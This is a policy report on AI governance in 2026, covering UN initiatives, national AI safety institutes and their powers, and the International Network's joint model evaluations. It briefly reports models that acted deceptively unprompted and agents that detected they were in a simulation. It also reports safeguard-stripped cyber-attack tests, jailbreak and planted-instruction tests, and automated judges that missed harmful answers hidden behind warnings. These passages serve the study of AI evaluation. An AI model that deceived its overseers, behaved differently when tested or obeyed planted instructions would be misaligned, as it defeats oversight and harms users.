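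The September 2026 meeting attracted more attention because of its speakers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, briefed the Council. So did Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had entered in July. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

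Amodei's requests, listed in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), were the most specific. He asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. The ban on weapons development would change less than common testing would. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its member states to develop these weapons by any means, and resolution 1540 obliges all states to outlaw such work by private groups, but no international rule obliges a developer to find out whether its model would help someone do it.

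The governments' replies showed that the Council was far from ordering anything. Barrot wanted an international framework, and the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

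Neither Hürriyet Daily News nor Arab News mentions any resolution or statement from the meeting. A vote does not seem to have been the purpose, since the diplomat in The Straits Times said the main objective was to draw attention to the practical risks. Kratsios objected to a global regulator. A resolution on incident reporting would not create one, so the American position leaves some room for a narrow resolution, though nobody appears to have tested how much.

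### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres tried another approach on 23 November, when he and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a one-day Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. He asked UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, he described a framework that would be globally inclusive, based on principles and backed by "independent and credible" oversight.

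According to allAfrica, the framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot manage all this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wants developers to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that other countries can learn from them.

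The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the UN Secretary-General wants a framework by next year. allAfrica quotes him calling on member states to "begin discussions" on one, so they would have to start and finish within his deadline. A year is a short time for this, since the cybercrime convention took five years to negotiate, though that was a treaty.

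The framework would not be binding. In HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that countries would use it to build their own safety arrangements. It has almost the same name as the AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, which an American standards agency published in 2023.

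It is difficult to see how the independent oversight would fit into a voluntary framework, because an overseer needs access to models and records and would have only the access that developers chose to give. Reports of the summit don't name an overseer or describe what would happen if it found a dangerous model. A voluntary arrangement could work if Guterres meant something like an audit of how well countries apply the framework, but independent evaluation of unreleased models would require laws in the countries where the developers are.

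The summit also produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes it as a political appeal by the hosts, without firm financial commitments, and found no evidence that the United States or China had promised anything. The hosts mainly urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for this purpose with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Call names no donors.

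### The gap between rich and poor countries

Gill illustrated the gap with figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. High-income countries together have about 500 incident-response teams, which deal with events such as cyberattacks, and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classifies about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team. If an AI agent broke into a bank or hospital in a country without one, the government would probably have to ask for help from abroad.

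A Scientific Panel brief on capacity-building, published the day before the summit, recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages. Models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer in California is unlikely to look for such failures in every small market, so some of this testing will happen only if it is done locally.

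The UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions for this kind of work, according to WAM (2026). Participants in Bridgetown proposed adding shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. A pool would let a group of small states test open-weight models, but it would not give them access to a closed model before its release, because the developer decides who gets it.

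Mottley wanted buyers to have more power. According to allAfrica, she agreed in Bridgetown that a frontier laboratory should have to pay when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needs a "kill switch" to shut off a model in an emergency. She argued that the switch has to be a condition of the sale. A small country has little leverage over a large American company, but a group of Caribbean or African states would have more if they put the same clause in their procurement contracts, and they wouldn't need the UN's permission to do it.

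A fair objection to the UN focusing on capacity is that more processors in Bridgetown do not make a model built in San Francisco any safer, and a fund for computing power could easily become a fund for AI adoption. The political argument for capacity is that governments put it first in the Geneva consultations, and they have the votes in the General Assembly. A safety framework that offered them nothing would be unlikely to get a majority, let alone be applied in 193 countries.

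### Who has to act next?

Member states now have to decide whether to act on Guterres's request. A Secretary-General can bring a threat to peace to the Security Council's attention and recommend almost anything to the Assembly, but has no vote in either. The request will have formal effect only if a government proposes a resolution to start the work or the co-chairs of the second Dialogue include the framework in their consultations. The second option looks easier, because the Assembly has already asked for those consultations and they fall within his year. Finland, Norway, France and Barbados have all called for stronger international action on AI, so any of them could plausibly sponsor a resolution.

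Guterres will not be in office to push for it, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council, which must recommend a successor to the Assembly, had not agreed on one at the start of December. Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal vote with 11 in favour and 4 against. In the previous round she had more than the nine votes she needs, but two permanent members opposed her, and a single veto can stop a candidate in the formal vote.

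If the Council doesn't agree in time, the post of Secretary-General becomes vacant on 1 January. Politis' *Στενεύουν τα χρονικά περιθώρια για την εκλογή νέου γενικού γραμματέα του ΟΗΕ* explains that the Charter does not automatically extend the old term or promote the deputy. The Council and the Assembly could appoint someone temporarily, but Patrika's *UN को नहीं मिल रहा नया बॉस!* reports that Guterres has refused to stay on in the interim.

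Governments could keep negotiating during a vacancy, since both organs can meet without a Secretary-General. But a vacancy would matter informally, because the framework is Guterres's proposal and a successor could let it drop without a vote. Guterres told reporters that he would advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI. At least one candidate may want to go further, judging by Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). But the five permanent members choose the Secretary-General in practice, and two of them are home to nearly all the frontier developers. They are unlikely to pick someone for being willing to regulate those companies.

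### Does the talking have to come first?

More than three years after the UN Security Council first met on frontier AI, neither the Council nor the General Assembly has required any government to control frontier models. This record supports the common complaint that the UN discusses problems without making decisions. Experts at a discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the Assembly would produce anything substantive unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues.

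Guterres replies that countries need comparable assessments and common terminology before they can act together. He is right about capability thresholds. Suppose governments agreed to meet whenever a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If American and Chinese testers used different methods and got different results, the governments would argue about whether the model had crossed the threshold instead of deciding how to respond.

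The ozone treaties are the best historical case for this approach. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not commit to specific cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two years later they agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol. But the governments at Vienna had also called for negotiations on a protocol and set a target date. The Dialogue has no similar mandate to negotiate, and Guterres's framework has a deadline but no negotiators yet.

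Governments can require developers to report serious incidents, such as their agents breaking into another company's computers, before agreeing on common tests. To do this, a government needs a definition of a serious incident and an office to receive the reports. Amodei asked the Council for an international reporting system, and Guterres asked in Bridgetown for more openness about incidents, so this is one area where governments could decide something soon.

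The Dialogue meets for only two days a year, so it is unlikely to produce the shared tests itself. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards, held a workshop on AI benchmarks in Geneva the day after the Dialogue closed, and that workshop was closer to the work required. One expert heard by Tanner and colleagues thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. Governments could give it that role in May 2027 by specifying in their common understandings who should write the shared test methods and by when.

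## What do national AI safety institutes do, and what powers do they have?

National AI safety institutes test frontier models, often before release, and report the results to the developer and their own government. The UN is asking countries to develop tests of this kind. Most institutes have no legal power over the companies whose models they test, so a developer can refuse to provide a model or release one despite alarming results. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which is part of a regulator, the European Commission.

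### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta work with it voluntarily. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, researchers usually remove many of the restrictions found in the public version of a model, set it difficult tasks such as finding weaknesses in software, and share the results with the developer, which can then strengthen its safeguards. Removing the restrictions shows what a criminal could do with the model after getting round them.

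The institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of the science ministry, DSIT. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year and calls the institute the world's best-funded agency of its kind.

The UK's AI Security Institute does not approve or ban models. In July 2025 an MP asked whether it would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, did not commit to any and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic tool, because a health regulator already supervises the hospital, but it makes less sense for a model that helps someone hack the hospital's computers, because no regulator supervises the hacker.

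The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports the group's view that the AI Security Institute has excellent technical staff but no connection to regulatory action.

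In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to look at stronger legal protections and how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She said that even the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

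### One test, from access to consequence

The institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, shows how much a test can influence events without legal force.

Anthropic voluntarily gave the institute access to Mythos before release. A British minister later told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and counted how many attempts completed every step.

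The institute published results showing that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April and that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the model became twice as capable in a month. The April result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, and the May result with a rate between about 26% and 88%. If two equally capable versions had nine successes between them, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck almost one time in five.

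The more important result is that the model could finish at all, and even one success would have shown that. The model still might not be able to do the same to a well-defended company, where staff watch for and respond to intruders.

Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, the British government responded to the April test with an open letter warning business leaders. The government wrote that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. It added that the institute now thought the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

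The institute could not have stopped the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose to limit the model to selected organisations. If Anthropic had decided to sell it to everyone, the institute could have told ministers and published its findings, but ministers had no power to block a model because of a test result. The evaluation was still useful because it gave British companies an early warning from a source other than the seller.

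### The American centre

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

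The centre also depends on agreements with developers. It had early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the new agreements allow tests before and after release, and that developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it evaluated in April, according to NIST.

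In June 2026 Donald Trump created a second route for government testing, in which the centre has only a small part. His Executive Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.
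2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

NIST's director is only one of the officials consulted on the design. The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The administration kept the resulting framework confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge its details. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked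 Trump to publish it.

The US government can block a model through export controls, which are separate from the centre's agreements. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department used these controls to order the company to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an episode that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* examines. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Reuters reported. A request is easier to refuse than an order, but OpenAI had just seen the government restrict a competitor's models.

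Some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. A bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to submit covered models for a 30-day review, which the government could extend once by 30 days. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the reviewers' recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The NSA would conduct the reviews, so even this bill would not give the centre the power to stop a release.

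### The European exception

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024. The office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, which applies to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Commission says the office used that year to collect information and hold technical discussions with developers about compliance.

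Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers, which WSGR Data Advisor (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) describe between them:

- **Information.** It can demand documents from a developer.
- **Evaluation.** It can obtain access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so.
- **Correction.** It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market.
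- **Fines.** It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The relevant figure for a large developer is the percentage. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine.

These powers fall short of a licensing system because a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The office therefore has to discover a problem and build a case. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act.

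As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fines, recalls or compulsory evaluations for general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must give companies a chance to respond and may have to defend its decisions in court. The powers may also work without a formal case, if developers answer questions more fully when refusing is expensive. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the discussions are private.

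Staffing is a more worrying explanation. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain found that the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement work and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff for all its tasks, which include promoting AI as well as supervising it.

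| | British institute | American centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | DSIT until a 2026 reorganisation; the AI minister now works in the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Founded | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 | 2024 |
| Latest staff and budget | More than 100 technical staff (2025); about £66 million a year | A "tiny" division, in the Associated Press's description; $10 million a year (2026) | More than 125 staff (2025), paid from EU funds |
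| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | EU law |
| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it block a release? | No | No, though the Commerce Department can restrict exports | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| Can it fine? | No | No | The Commission can |

### Six other countries

Japan and Singapore opened institutes in 2024, neither of which is a regulator. Japan's is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, and works mainly on test methods and guidance. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada opened an institute inside its industry ministry in November 2024, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. It mostly funds and carries out research.

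South Korea also opened its institute in November 2024, within a state research laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. The country has had a general AI law since January 2026, but the science ministry enforces it, not the institute. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer.

India announced an institute in January 2025. It is a network of universities and other research bodies, with a coordinating hub under the government's IndiaAI Mission.

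China has the sharpest division between research and regulatory power. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which several universities and laboratories launched in February 2025, represents Chinese AI safety research abroad but is not a regulator. The Cyberspace Administration of China is a regulator, and public chatbots must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before they launch. The Chinese state can therefore keep a chatbot off the domestic market, which neither the British nor the American institute can do. But its reviews were designed largely to control content, and a model that passes a test for forbidden political statements may still be good at hacking. Neither India nor China is among the ten members of the Network listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

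### How institutes differ from multilateral bodies

A national institute can test unreleased models, but it represents only one government. The EU's AI Office covers more governments, with legal powers across 27 countries. A UN body can address almost every government but has no models to test.

| | National institutes | EU AI Office | UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer agrees and its government does not object | Advance notice by law; powers to demand access mainly concern models offered in the EU | None |
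| Technical staff | More than 100 in Britain, fewer in most other countries | Technical specialists alongside lawyers and policy staff | 40 experts with other jobs, and a secretariat |
| Speed | Days or weeks for a test | Probably months for a formal case | One report and one meeting a year, with briefs in between |
| Legal power | Usually none over developers | Information, evaluation, market restrictions and fines | None |
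| Accountability | National ministers and parliaments | The Commission, the European Parliament and EU courts | The General Assembly |
| Breadth of membership | One country | 27 countries | Open to all 193 UN members |

Institutes are faster partly because they can publish without waiting for governments to agree. They can also keep secrets, which makes developers more willing to give them access but the institutes harder to hold to account. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had provided models before release, Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing.

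Parliament has had trouble getting a meeting with the institute. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director that a meeting request from July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. He added in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the date the institute eventually proposed fell in a recess. The delay is a small matter, but an institute without statutory duties has no fixed obligation to report, so Parliament learns what ministers and officials decide to tell it.

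### When access stops

Critics of voluntary testing have long warned that a developer could withdraw its cooperation. The British institute lost access to a model in September 2026, though the decision may not have been the developer's.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the company had declined to submit the model, but the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter to Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had access.

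On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and called this the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, Anthropic may simply have been following that policy. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release that month (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Either the policy had exceptions or American officials had already finished testing Astra.

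The interruption was short. In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

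The obvious remedy is a British law that makes access a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would help with a reluctant company if it wanted British customers enough to comply. It would help much less if the American government objected, because that government could use export controls to forbid the company from handing the model over. The EU has the same weakness. If the EU and the American government gave a developer conflicting orders, the developer could keep its model out of Europe, leaving the AI Office with nothing to test.

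In July, Oxford academics warned MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems, and a House of Commons committee reached a similar conclusion the next day (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). The paper described by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of leaving access to commercial contracts. For a country in Britain's position, an agreement between governments is the better remedy because the other government can overrule the developer. A guarantee could still fail in a crisis, when Britain would most want access to the model.

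### When governments change the mandate

In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Critics took this to mean that the institutes would stop working on risks their governments no longer cared about. The evidence since then supports the criticism much more strongly for the American institute than for the British one.

Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The official announcement, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the announcement, at least for anyone who wanted the institute to study discrimination. He was more convincing on loss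 of control. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. The institute has since reported models that acted deceptively without instructions to do so, which suggests that it has not confined itself to crime.

The first renaming of the American institute changed its work less than the new name suggested. The centre still tested models before release and extended its agreements from two companies to five, though NIST renegotiated the existing agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

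The US centre hired a director in April 2026 who was out within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. The reports do not identify any altered findings, but outsiders cannot check for changes while the centre's research is unpublished.

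Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by writing it into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee advanced a bill to do this in June. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), the bill's sponsors hope the House will pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and it would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would be ten times the centre's present budget. The bill would not by itself guarantee the centre an independent director or stop a president from sending the most important models to the NSA instead.

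## How do the national institutes work together?

Nine national institutes and the EU AI Office belong to the Network, now officially called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare test methods, publish guidance for evaluators and have run three joint testing exercises. No member has to follow the guidance or accept another member's results.

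### A forum without a treaty

The Network grew out of the Seoul summit, where governments released the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. The members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

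The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) sets four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common testing practices, shared ways of interpreting tests, and help for countries at all levels of development to take part. The members only "plan" to share research results "as appropriate", which leaves each government free to withhold results.

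The statement is a political declaration, so the Network has no legal power over its members or AI companies. China is not a member, so the institutes can test Chinese open-weight models, but the Network includes no Chinese institute they could ask about closed ones.

The mission statement provides for no secretariat or budget, and the members' own staff do the work. Seventy people from nine members contributed to the third exercise. Australia brought in experts from outside its government office, including CSIRO's Data61 and a university institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The $11 million that delegates pledged in San Francisco was for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI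 Safety Institutes* (2024). This arrangement costs little, but it makes the Network dependent on each government's budget and continued interest.

### Three joint exercises

In November 2024, before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks listed by Korea AISI: GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (general knowledge in 14 languages). None of these measures whether a model is dangerous. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The Korean institute's main lesson was that the institutes needed to align their methods.

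**February 2025.** Singapore and Japan led a test of whether safeguards hold in different languages, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe. Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity. The multilingual strand covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. It worked as follows:

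1. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.
2. Singapore put the prompts to both models.
3. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.
4. Human annotators judged the answers too, and their verdict prevailed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

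The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and the United States did not take part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a harmful instruction planted in a file or website, or handled a risky but innocent request safely. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates across the languages of about 33% to 57% for a large closed model and 14% to 35% for a smaller open one.

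Not all of these failures were harmful, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or misusing a tool. Roughly 30% of benign tasks in English ended in an execution failure. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently with a real bank account.

### Why two laboratories get different scores

In the second exercise, human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable, while the automated judge flagged only 41. All 41 were among the 81, so the judge missed about half of the bad answers. A laboratory using human annotators would therefore report a failure rate of 20%, and one using the judge would report 10% for the same answers. Vij and colleagues found that such judges often rated an answer acceptable when it opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

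Human annotators also disagree. Two answers, one in English and one in French, described similar ways to disable copyright protection. The French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, but the English annotator did not. Local law can also change the correct verdict. The Canadian institute pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt meant to test respect for copyright did not test it there. In Britain the poem is protected until the end of 2035.

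Differences also arise from how the tests are run. In the cybersecurity strand of the third exercise, the British, EU and Australian offices gave two open models hacking puzzles and varied one setting at a time. For 45 of the 79 tasks in a benchmark called Intercode, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a laboratory that tried each task once could easily get a different result from one that tried each task ten times and counted any success. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate but not the other's.

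The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, which is encouraging for comparisons between laboratories. Doubling the amount of text a model could process barely helped, even though one model had used up its allowance on about 81% of the tasks it failed on Cybench, the harder benchmark. Seah and colleagues tested only two models in this strand, so other models may respond differently.

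### Who runs the tests?

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to classify each member's role in all three exercises. The pilot report names only the members that led the pilot, so the other members' roles in it are unknown.

| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it is known to have run models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
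| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role grew from annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to also writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. But Singapore ran those tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. The automated judges in that exercise disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give a country authority over it. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of the work.

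Canada's position is much like Kenya's, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The reports also don't show whether either country wanted to run models. Dividing the labour is a sensible way to develop methods, since ten institutes don't need to repeat every run. But it works poorly for checking results, because a member that has never run the test can't tell whether the laboratory that ran it made a mistake.

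### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, confirmed the Network's current name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

In February 2026 AISI, the British institute, published eight points of consensus. Evaluators should:

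- define their objective before they start;
- explain their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose;
- check the quality of their results;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and design tests that reflect real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members and the companies they consulted could not settle five questions: whether an evaluation needs a risk model (an account of how the measured ability could cause harm); what to test first when resources are short; what to publish and what to keep secret; how flexible report templates should be; and how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it.

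The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, which is for third-party evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, comparable settings and scoring, ways of drawing out a model's full ability, and record-keeping. Three institutes also wrote papers giving their own views on questions that remain open. Singapore's institute discussed testing whole systems. France's advised evaluators to begin with light tests and to ask which decision a result could change. Canada's argued for as much transparency as possible, except about hazardous test data and ways of defeating safeguards.

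The new name looks like a retreat from safety. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that an American industry consortium attached to NIST did the same in 2026. In 2024 the members wrote about minimising harm, while the announcement from San Diego concentrated on trust and adoption. The disagreement over risk models is stronger evidence. An evaluator without a risk model can measure an ability precisely and still be unable to tell a minister whether it matters.

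On the other reading, the members narrowed the Network to work that all ten could do. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move towards rigorous and comparable evaluation. The joint exercises were already mainly about methods, and the reports on the second and third both describe the test results as secondary. The United States can also support measurement while opposing a global regulator. It remains a member, and the 2026 guidance builds on a NIST publication.

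The second reading explains the new name better, but the members have since done less testing together. Adan and colleagues checked in October 2026 and found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The members could have kept testing AI together while agreeing on how to measure it. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, is more positive. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she calls the Network one of the summits' "most tangible policy innovations" and wants to link it to the UN's Scientific Panel. The Panel would benefit most if the members had new results to share.

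### When could one country rely on another's test?

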